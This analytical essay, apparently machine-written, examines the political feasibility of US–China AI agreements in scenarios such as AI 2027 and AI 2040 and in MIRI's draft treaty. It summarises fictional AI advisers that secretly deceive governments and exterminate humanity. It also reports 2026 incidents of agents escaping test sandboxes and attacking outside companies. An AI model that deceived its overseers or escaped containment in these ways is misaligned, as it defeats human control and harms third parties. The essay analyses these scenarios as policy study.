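# The Feasibility of Far-Reaching International AI Agreements in Scenario Exercises

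## Kinds of scenario exercise and meanings of feasibility

A scenario exercise is an account of a possible future that people write or act out to explore or test decisions. Planners have long used such accounts. Shell publishes scenarios of energy supply, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, combines stories about how societies develop with modelled economic baselines. Researchers now write scenarios for advanced AI as well, and in many of them the outcome depends on whether the United States, China and others sign an agreement that limits AI development. Critics often object that no such agreement is politically feasible. The strength of that objection depends on what they mean by "feasible" and on the kind of scenario they are reading, because a forecast and a recommendation can be wrong in different ways.

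### What a scenario is for

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen. Explorative scenarios address what can happen, usually in sets so that readers can compare several futures. Normative scenarios start with a target and show how people could reach it. The scheme also has finer divisions, listed in FoAM's wiki *scenario methods*. The relevant one here is the "what-if" scenario, which predicts what will happen if a specified event occurs.

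There are AI scenarios of all three kinds. *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario gave the team's best guess, at each point, of what was most likely to happen next. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is explorative. In one of its futures, "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and ends up doing useful but narrow work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is normative and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

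Using the explorative method, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, each of which is either true or false in a given future. One of the nine is a multilateral AI safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. Readers can therefore compare a world with the agreement to one without it, but including the agreement as a factor gives no reason to expect either.

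One study can mix the types, as Börjeson and colleagues point out, and van Notten (2003) describes hybrids as common in practice. *AI 2040* is a hybrid. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". This is a stipulated choice, meaning a decision that is assumed rather than derived from the actor's incentives. *AI 2040* then tries to work out what would really follow from that choice. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny", and he thinks that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody games them out in detail. *AI 2040* is therefore in large part a what-if forecast based on a stipulated choice. It does not predict that governments will make this choice, so the objection that they never will does not contradict it, but showing that the deal would have quite different consequences would reveal a real fault.

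Friedman rejects that defence in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which the policy depends. He is right that the stipulated choice is the one part of the plan that this kind of exercise leaves untested. Whether that makes the plan infeasible depends partly on what feasibility means.

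Backcasting is the method that best fits the normative question. The analyst fixes a desired end, asks what must be in place just before it, and works back step by step to the present. For AI, the end might be a superintelligent system in 2040 that people can control. The analyst would then ask what inspections had to be running in 2035, what treaty had to exist before the inspections, and who had to want the treaty. *AI 2040* also has a desired end, but its story runs forwards, year by year. A backcast is good for finding the steps that a goal needs, but it does not show that anybody would take them.

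All of these are written scenarios, in which one team of authors decides what every government does. In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AI systems and make the decisions, usually with a facilitator who tells them the results of their moves. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI strategy, works like this, and so do the exercises that the research institute RAND runs. The facilitator can present an agreement, but the person playing China's government decides whether to sign it, and that person may know little about how Chinese officials think.

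### What the agreement would limit

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo adds that it would also be faster and cheaper. He told Lawfare that nobody has it yet and that the companies say openly that they are trying to build it. The quickest route may be to automate AI research itself. If AI systems can write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and train their successors, then the successors can do the same work better, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the very rapid progress it might produce is called an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo said that the process had already started, in that AI systems were writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company had fully automated its research. He said that nobody knows how much faster research would go if it were fully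 automated.

He also ranked the reasons for wanting a delay: humans might lose control of the systems, whoever controls them might gain enormous power over everybody else, and rival states might go to war over them. Lost jobs and terrorists with biological weapons rank lower. The case for turning to governments does not depend on this ranking. A single company that slows down leaves its competitors free to carry on, and a single country is in much the same position.

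Compute means the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. Proposals for limits tend to begin with compute because chips are physical objects that can be counted, unlike ideas for better algorithms. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example by sending inspectors to a data centre.

A far-reaching agreement binds states to limit frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) and to let others check that they do. Summit declarations, crisis hotlines and voluntary company pledges do not meet this definition. A declaration records shared principles but leaves signatories free to continue as before, a hotline lets leaders talk during a crisis, and voluntary pledges bind no state and allow companies to withdraw.

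The Centre for Future Generations uses a similar definition. For its switch to count as "on", at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, must set up a binding framework. The framework must restrict the development of AI models above some threshold of compute, risk or capability, either everywhere or everywhere outside designated international companies. The definition does not require verification, so an agreement that nobody could verify would still count. A deal between only the United States and China would not count, however tightly it bound them, although such a deal is central to Plan A, the course that *AI 2040* recommends. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe Plan A as an agreement between the two countries to slow AI development. Two people who have the same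 expectations about what will happen can therefore give very different odds for "an international AI agreement" because they define it differently.

### Feasible, likely, and willing

*Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) uses a simple example to show that "will not" is no evidence of "cannot". Estlund could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture. The probability that he will is close to zero, but the only obstacle is that he doesn't want to. Southwood gives a similar political example in *The feasibility issue*. Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu, although it would be perfectly feasible for it to do so.

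Since feasibility cannot be plain probability or bare possibility, many philosophers look for something between the two by asking how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries. Bare possibility is too weak because even an amateur could perform successful heart surgery through a series of lucky accidents. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith built two tests on this idea, both quoted in full in Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). Their yes-or-no test rules out an outcome if bringing it about would break a hard constraint, one that nobody can overcome. Their comparative test ranks the remaining outcomes by how likely an agent who tries for each is to succeed, given the soft constraints, which make success harder without excluding it.

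Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts both tests into symbols. Let O be an outcome and A an action that is open to some agent:

- Binary feasibility: O is feasible if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0.
- Scalar feasibility: SF(O) = P(O | max A), where max A is the action that gives O its best chance.

Hard constraints include the laws of logic and nature, as well as some temporary limits, such as the absolute limit of a budget. An AI agreement would face a temporary hard constraint if it required inspections with an instrument nobody has yet invented, which are impossible now but might be possible in five years. Soft constraints include economic, institutional and cultural facts. For example, the US Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties makes ratification less likely but not impossible. Lawford-Smith thinks the binary test rules out little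 in politics, since few serious proposals break a law of nature, and that the useful question is how feasible a proposal is.

Her treatment of motivation is the most useful part of her account for international agreements, but also the most awkward. An agent's own reluctance doesn't count against feasibility, but other people's reluctance does. Her example is emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving the country, because he need only decide to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim. The feasibility of an AI agreement likewise depends on the agent in question, so calling one feasible is incomplete without specifying for whom. If the question is what the US president can achieve, the Chinese government's unwillingness is an obstacle and the president's own is not. If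 the question is what the Chinese government can achieve, the reverse is true.

Treating the two governments as one agent and asking what would happen if both tried does not solve this problem, because it assumes away the difficulty of getting them to try. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, gives the example of a plan for everyone on Earth to touch their own nose next Tuesday. If everyone tried, nearly everyone would succeed, so the "if they tried" account absurdly implies that the plan is highly feasible, more so than a football team's carrying out a good attacking move, even though getting billions of people to try would be very hard. A scenario in which Washington and Beijing are both assumed to want a deal has a milder version of this problem, since there are only two parties and they still have to settle the terms.

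Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects more generally that many ordinary judgments of feasibility are about obstacles that keep people from trying, which an account that assumes they try cannot capture. A president who expects to lose office for proposing an AI treaty faces such an obstacle. A political adviser assessing the treaty's feasibility would hardly ignore it, even if it can be described as mere unwillingness.

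Estlund offers only a partial defence of normative scenarios. His argument protects standards of justice, which can be correct even if no society ever meets them. He is harsher about practical plans. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually tend to behave. His distinction answers the critic who argues "they won't, therefore they can't", but Plan A is a practical plan, so the planner must still ask what governments are likely to do.

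The most workable definition of political feasibility is how likely the relevant actors are to bring about an outcome if they try, as distinct from how likely they are to try. Lawford-Smith notes that the philosopher Juha Räikkä instead uses the term for the presence of political will, and a journalist who calls a treaty politically infeasible may well mean only that nobody in power wants it.

### Four questions about any agreement

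Authors who put a far-reaching agreement into a scenario have to answer four questions, whether or not they notice that they are doing so:

- Will leaders want it?
- Can the parties agree on terms?
- Can each side check that the other complies?
- Will it last?

Only the question about leaders concerns willingness to try. The others concern success once the parties are trying. If W stands for will, T for terms that everyone accepts, V for workable verification and L for an agreement that lasts, the chance of the whole is a chain of conditional probabilities:

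P(W) × P(T | W) × P(V | W and T) × P(L | W, T and V)

Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a probability of one half. The product is then about 6 percent. Authors who stipulate the will set P(W) to 1, which raises the product to 12.5 percent. Both numbers are legitimate, since the larger measures feasibility for the parties together and the smaller measures likelihood, but confusing them produces an error of a factor of two. A lower estimate of P(W) could make the error much larger.

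The links also affect one another, so analysts cannot estimate each link's probability separately and multiply the results. A government that doubts it could detect cheating has less reason to want a deal. A military may refuse terms that make checking easier, such as letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

The durability of an agreement matters even to the decision to sign it. Lawford-Smith counts stability as part of feasibility, on the ground that a political recommendation comes with a time span, stated or not. In an example from Estlund, a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with them, but it will not comply even if it builds them. Arguably, it then ought not to build them, although building and complying would have been best. Similarly, a government that restrains its own AI companies under a treaty that the other side is going to break may end up worse off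 than if it had never signed.

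## How written scenarios bring an agreement about

### The two deals in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, up to a decision in late 2027. By then OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has sped up the company's research fifty-fold, and nobody there is sure that Agent-4 is aligned, i.e. that it has the goals its makers intended. DeepCent is two months behind. In one ending OpenBrain continues with Agent-4, and in the other it shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems. In both endings, the United States and China make a deal, and AI systems do much of the negotiating.

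In the race ending, the deal comes in 2029, after an arms build-up on both sides. Superintelligent advisers in each country propose that the two governments replace their national AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to benefit everyone. The diplomats who negotiate the wording don't know that the advisers have designed Consensus-1 to serve the advisers' own goals, and in 2030 the AIs wipe out humanity.

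In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese leaders meet with their AI advisers and reach a deal in 2028. Under the resulting treaty, both countries move to tamper-evident chips that will run only a treaty-abiding AI. The American adviser is loyal, but the Chinese one secretly trades away its government's position in return for a share of the resources of outer space.

Neither deal is much evidence that governments could reach one, because superhuman negotiators find the terms and at least one government signs without knowing what its adviser has arranged. *AI 2027* also cautions that its happier ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and it does not endorse many of the actions in that ending. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likens that ending to a "hail mary pass" that is allowed to succeed to show that success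 is possible in theory. He considers it a strong criticism of *AI 2027* that it laid out two futures without telling anyone what to do. *AI 2040*, by the same team, tries to supply that advice.

### Plan A from the present to 2040

*AI 2040* allows only the United States to behave unrealistically. Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote a smaller part of the new text, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States gets some extra foresight and determination and makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves naturally, "including trying to thwart America when incentivized to do so". The scenario can therefore assume a wise president, but it has to show that China would have its own reasons to agree.

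The story opens in a world much like that of *AI 2027*. Without decisive government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces the US government that it has no control over events, while analysts keep warning that slowing down alone would give China the lead. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president has to choose among strategies ranging from racing ahead, through sabotaging rival projects, to a complete shutdown (Plan S). The president proposes joint regulation to China, and China accepts. According to Alexander, the authors worked harder to justify this acceptance than almost any other part of the story.

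The deal has to work between parties who each expect the other to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move both new and existing chips into data centres that the other side may audit. The July 2026 version estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and assumes that a cheating party hides the rest and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The deal also includes mutually assured compute destruction, which gives each side the means to destroy the other's newly built compute if the deal fails. In Friedman's account, Chinese data centres are built in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make that threat real.

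AI development then speeds up again, under supervision. From the early 2030s the existing companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies' research is open to the public, and the models are available worldwide. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. In 2033 the US government starts paying each citizen a yearly dividend of $25,000, and by 2035 the dividend reaches $1.6 million, in dollars adjusted for a steep fall in prices.

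In the mid-2030s the two governments stop making AIs more capable once they are about as capable as the best human experts. They put these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AIs watch everything they do. By 2040 the researchers are confident enough to give aligned AIs the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to run day-to-day policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon after.

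These events happen for different kinds of reasons. Some happen because the authors assume the United States makes a good decision, some because somebody has a motive to bring them about, and some because the authors hope they would happen. The labels in the table are inferred from the reasons the authors and contributors gave.

| When | Event in Plan A | How it enters the story | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
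| Before the deal | The US runs a crash programme to develop verification technology | Stipulated | A good American choice; without it the deal could not work |
| 2029 | The president chooses a deal with China over racing, sabotage or shutdown | Stipulated | The rule that America chooses well |
| 2029 | China accepts | Derived from incentives | China is behind, so an enforced tie favours it; it also shares some of America's fears |
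| After the deal | A cheating party hides 1.5 percent of existing chips | Derived from incentives | A worst case, which the deal has to survive |
| Early 2030s | Other countries join | Partly derived, partly hoped for | They gain from joining, but Alexander calls their inclusion a "nice gesture" |
| 2031 | Both countries ban a risky training method | Hoped for | The two leaders bargain, and no agreed procedure settles the matter |
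| 2033 | The dividend begins | Hoped for | AI forecasting tools are supposed to have improved voters' and politicians' judgement |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries stop at the level of top human experts | Stipulated for the US, hoped for in China | Both must still put safety ahead of advantage |
| Late 2030s | Research with these AIs solves alignment | Hoped for | A technical guess |
| 2040 | Aligned AIs get the final say over nuclear launch | Hoped for | Every earlier step must have succeeded |

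China's acceptance, which many critics do not find credible, is one of the few steps that the scenario defends by appeal to somebody's interests. It offers no comparable defence of the American choice. After 2030 the scenario relies on hopes, and Alexander himself calls the years of abundance a "pleasant fantasy".

The 2031 ban shows how the rule loosens. A Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety checks that rely on studying a model before anyone uses it. American regulators want a ban, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if America bans the method too. Xi could just as plausibly have refused. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that readers cannot tell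 whether such wise joint decisions are hopes or forecasts of how the two powers would act.

### Why write a policy out as a story

*AI 2040* presents its policy as a narrative to subject it to scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project described this test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* while it was still preparing *AI 2040*. A proposal passes if somebody can write a plausible course of events in which adopting it makes the world better.

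The paper's example of legal liability illustrates the test. Suppose that Congress has made AI companies strictly liable for the harm they cause, and add that law to *AI 2027* at the moment when OpenBrain must decide what to do about Agent-4. Pressing on risks losing control of the system, and shutting it down gives the lead to DeepCent. The law may have stopped some risky product launches earlier, but it does nothing to resolve this dilemma. The paper allows that liability might matter more in a different scenario, such as one where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. In that case, supporters of liability ought to write that scenario so that people can argue about how likely it is.

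For international agreements, the most useful part of the method is checking whether the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. A writer who proposes an AI treaty may forget that the signatories were racing until just before they signed and are probably still looking for a way out. Asking what each of them would do next brings cheating into the scenario, so the writer has to show how the treaty would deal with it.

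The team wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. When they wrote the pause down, they noticed that much of the verification technology that a robust agreement would need did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines, and they say that this changed their current policy priorities as well as the plot. This example is the best evidence for the method, because it produced advice that a government could follow now, before anybody knows whether there will be a deal.

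The AI Futures Project admits that passing the test proves rather little. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on seeing one, but should not award the contract merely because it exists. The team also warns that a story follows a single path and does not show which steps its writers are sure of. Writing in detail can make them too confident, since people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. As a remedy, the team suggests writing many scenarios with different starting conditions.

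*AI 2040* follows that advice only in part. It has side branches in which China cheats aggressively or regulators approve faulty safety arguments, but only short scenarios for the rival plans. One of the authors told AI Futures Project readers, in the discussion of the launch post, that he had written these in less detail and let them trail off without a definite outcome. Plan A has therefore been tested harder than the alternatives. This alone lets a reader find more faults in it, but the reader still cannot tell from the scenarios how a shutdown would fare if it were followed to 2040 with the same care.

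### A treaty without a story

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead provides the full text of a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's beneficial AI.

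The draft is a treaty text that governments could take up if they come to want one, and Scher and colleagues say outright that the political will does not yet exist. It includes no election, wise president or telephone call to Xi to bring the agreement about. Friedman's complaint about stipulation therefore largely does not apply, because a treaty text does not depend on pretending that leaders have already agreed.

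Writing a scenario does not force the writer to specify an agreement's terms, though. Someone drafting treaty articles may miss the sort of gap that led the *AI 2040* team to add a verification programme, because they do not have to ask what happens in the third year, when one party has second thoughts. But they do have to state what the parties are forbidden to do and who decides disputes, and *AI 2040* is thinnest on these points. The essay *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario describes at length how each side could destroy the other's compute, but offers no procedure for settling a disagreement before it comes to that. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better design, and thought that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present. The essay's author answered that the missing structure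 would itself deter governments from signing. That seems right, at least for a deal that asks each side to leave a large part of its economy open to destruction by its main rival.

### Whether a stress test may assume the politics

Friedman's objection to the stipulated choice is stronger given the authors' own method, scenario scrutiny, which is meant to expose faults such as an actor who fails to follow its incentives "for no apparent reason". The American government in *AI 2040* looks like such an actor. The authors' guidance does allow for actors who don't serve their own interests well, provided that the reasons are explicit. The scenario openly acknowledges that the government departs from its incentives, but the reason is that the authors wanted it to.

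This approach has a fair defence. A president's adviser has to suppose that the president might take the advice, or no advice could be tested. Kokotajlo argues roughly this in a remark that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. The postscript to *AI 2040*, which Algorism quotes, asks critics to compare the plan with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. Alexander adds an argument about timing from the economist Milton Friedman, that political change comes in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

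These replies support the assumption that a president wants the deal, but they give less support to the further assumption that the country can then carry it out. Friedman lists the obstacles a president would face. Private firms own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, individual states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He also argues that a government can be good at some tasks and bad at others. China is good at directing firms and mobilising industry but much worse at open auditing, while America is roughly the reverse, and Plan A requires each country to have both sets of strengths.

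This part of the objection holds, because "America chooses well" is an assumption about legislators, judges, company boards and voters over more than a decade, not just about one decision-maker. Under Lawford-Smith's test, their reluctance reduces what a president could feasibly achieve, so assuming it away makes the plan look more feasible than the scenario has shown it to be.

The rule also keeps the scenario from fully following some incentives inside the United States. In a comment on the AI Futures Project launch post, a reader noted that presidential candidates in the scenario try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The reader asked why, if voters distrust the companies that much, no government takes them over. The United States has legal tools and precedents for doing so, and it once banned alcohol. If American politicians in the scenario had followed their incentives, as Chinese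 leaders were meant to, the scenario would have needed an answer to the reader's question.

Mowshowitz replies to the general charge of political naivety with the example of COVID-19. In January 2020 hardly anybody would have believed in months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in cash payments, and then both happened. This shows that governments can adopt drastic measures soon after those measures looked absurd. But each government locked down on its own authority, and none had to open its most valuable industry to a rival's inspectors. Mowshowitz also argues that any good plan for changing the world must bring about several unlikely events, though he grants that it should rely on as few as possible. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, makes a more useful point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks Plan A would still do good if governments carried it out partly or badly,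 because verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. If he is right, the plan could still help even if America fell well short of the perfect version that the scenario stipulates. A scenario with a mediocre president and an obstructive Congress would test that, and it would answer Friedman better than any argument about method.

Friedman prefers to start small, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and domestic laws that outlast a change of leader. Plan A would then be a distant possible endpoint. His sequence relies less on anyone's wisdom, but it has not been tested in a scenario either, and the first thing to test would be whether it is fast enough. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as *AI 2040* assumes, a treaty that grows by small steps may still be at the pilot inspection stage by then.

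### Which parts are goals and which are predictions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the team criticise and improve drafts of Plan A, published his remaining doubts under the title "Selective Optimism". Mowshowitz reports that Ngo calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which were included for realism. His main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040, which might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. Readers need to know which it is to understand what the authors recommend, but they can't tell from the story, because it leaves out both implausible and undesirable options.

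The authors' allies have unintentionally supplied evidence for him. Mowshowitz says that he would prefer a slower handover than the scenario's, and that the authors would too. Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs then asked to have until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should agree. So one of the most striking events in the story is not a recommendation, and not quite a prediction, though someone who read only the scenario could easily take it for both.

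Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, answered by pointing to a supplement that shows which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. The supplement meets much of the complaint for readers who open it, but most won't. Mowshowitz defends the scenario by arguing that every story must choose one path and balance hope against realism along it, and that telling no stories would be far worse. He is right about stories in general, but Ngo only wanted readers to be able to tell the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

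Ngo had also advised removing every date after the signing of the deal, because the pace from then on would depend on things nobody can foresee, such as how fast alignment research goes. Mowshowitz disagrees. He says the first criticism of a plan without dates would have been that it had none, and that people who stop at a headline were never going to engage with the details. But he also predicts that most people who discuss Plan A will not have read it and will know it from about five points, one of which is superintelligence by 2040. If so, many more people will hear the date than will read any note explaining how seriously to take it.

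## Where the political will is assumed to come from

*AI 2040* has to explain how, in about three years, a US government that promotes AI comes to ask China to help restrain it. In the scenario, alarming incidents worry the public, the worry dominates an election, the winner commits to a deal, and the companies then have to comply. *AI 2040* stipulates the president's choice in 2029, but the earlier steps are meant to make that choice believable, and readers can already check some of them against the events of 2026.

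MIRI's draft treaty skips most of the chain. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) doesn't want to wait for a frightening incident, because nobody knows at what point AI becomes uncontrollable, and he compares continuing development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

| Link | *AI 2040* | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Several alarming releases convince Washington that it has lost control | Not relied on; governments should stop before the danger is plain |
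| Public concern | Strong enough by 2028 to shape national politics | No account of how it grows; Scher grants that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous |
| Election | Candidates in 2028 compete with rival plans for AI | No role |
| Commitment | The new president chooses a deal with China in 2029 | Assumed, since the text is for governments that already want a treaty |
| Companies | They stay private and follow the new rules | They report their chips and move them to monitored sites, mostly because they obey the law |

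### Incidents and public concern

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the scenario's incidents "Mythos moments", after a 2026 Anthropic model. Real incidents of this kind have happened at least as early as the scenario assumed. Mowshowitz wrote on TheZvi that the US government's response to the real Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber-security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in a brief independent investigation, published in August, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Kokotajlo's interviewer noted on Lawfare that Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and hacked outsiders.

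Some of the clearest calls for restraint came from inside the industry. About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter, which encouraged him because the companies had until recently planned to race. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The July incident cannot explain all of this, because Anthropic had already asked in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

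After the incident, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate for Plan D, in which the companies race on as before, from 30 to 20 percent. Most of the ten points taken from Plan D went to other courses, such as a short slowdown that keeps America ahead. A frightening incident may persuade people that the present course is bad without persuading them that a deal with China is the answer.

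The wider public dislikes AI but doesn't vote on it much yet. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a post on an AI-safety forum, warns against overestimating the issue, since a third of voters name the economy as most important. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a survey that ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. But the survey also found that AI had risen more than any other issue over the past year, passing guns, abortion and climate change. If it keeps rising at a similar rate, a 2028 election in which AI is a major issue is plausible.

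The nature of the public's worries is a bigger problem for the scenario. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79 percent of the public fear the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. It describes voters who see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. A candidate can respond to that with a tax on AI companies, a cash payment or a ban on certain layoffs, none of which requires negotiating with China. The forum post suggests one indirect route to a slowdown, in which an outcry over jobs leads to a temporary ban on systems that can do a person's whole job. This would slow AI development for reasons that have little to do with losing control of it.

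A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project launch post argues that politicians connect AI policy to China only if they already believe there is a race to superintelligence. Americans who do connect the two may want to go faster. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked 2,000 people how much it matters that the United States leads the world in AI. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent chose six or higher, and 37 percent chose ten. The survey didn't ask whether they would give up some of that lead for a verified deal, so it doesn't show that they would refuse one. But a president who proposed a deal that left the United States level with China would have to explain why that was better than leading.

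Ngo has criticised *AI 2040* for reinforcing the idea of a race. He thinks it may be better to reject the premise, because a country that loses control of its own AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and that the team used race language because policymakers in Washington already think that way. Ngo's framing makes restraint look sensible even without China's cooperation, but it requires politicians to accept the most contested claim in the debate, that nobody could control the winning system.

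### An election and a president

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, so the prediction has now spread beyond people who write scenarios about superintelligence. He also admits that AI was a nonfactor in 2024 and that Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues doesn't list it. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) makes the same prediction, largely because AI separates the growth of wealth from jobs and wages. Kokotajlo bases his on the scale of the industry, since AI companies could be spending more on data centres by 2028 than the whole US military budget. He says he isn't confident about the election, and events in 2026 can't settle the question.

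An election about AI could still produce a president who wants to race, tax the AI companies or take them over. In an interview quoted by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives a domestic reason to want a deal instead. He argues that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, but superintelligence would be useful in internal power struggles, so Americans who want to keep their democracy should want limits on it. This is a good argument to put to Congress, the courts and the opposition, but it may be less persuasive to a president who expects to be in control.

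In 2026 President Donald Trump has begun a dialogue with China on AI but has not moved towards limiting the technology. He entered the year vowing to promote AI even as voters began to voice doubts (Niquette and Cook, 2025, *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried*). In September he met Xi at the White House, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. At the same time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A few days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never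 to "stifle" AI.

The dialogue's American name makes it look more ambitious than it is. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments' statements, as reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the name doesn't mean he has accepted any theory about machines that outdo every human expert.

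On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported his speech, also said that the two presidents were expected to meet in Miami in December, for the fourth time that year. Regular meetings and shared test methods would help anyone who later tried to negotiate a treaty, but they would not limit what either country may build.

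Trump's refusal doesn't contradict *AI 2040*, because in the scenario nothing important happens until his successor takes office. It is a more serious problem for Kokotajlo, who expects AI to advance faster than it does in the scenario. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, the election that is supposed to supply the political will would put a new president in office slightly too late, in January 2029.

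### What fear did for nuclear arms control

The most encouraging precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August, less than a year after the crisis, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a binding ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

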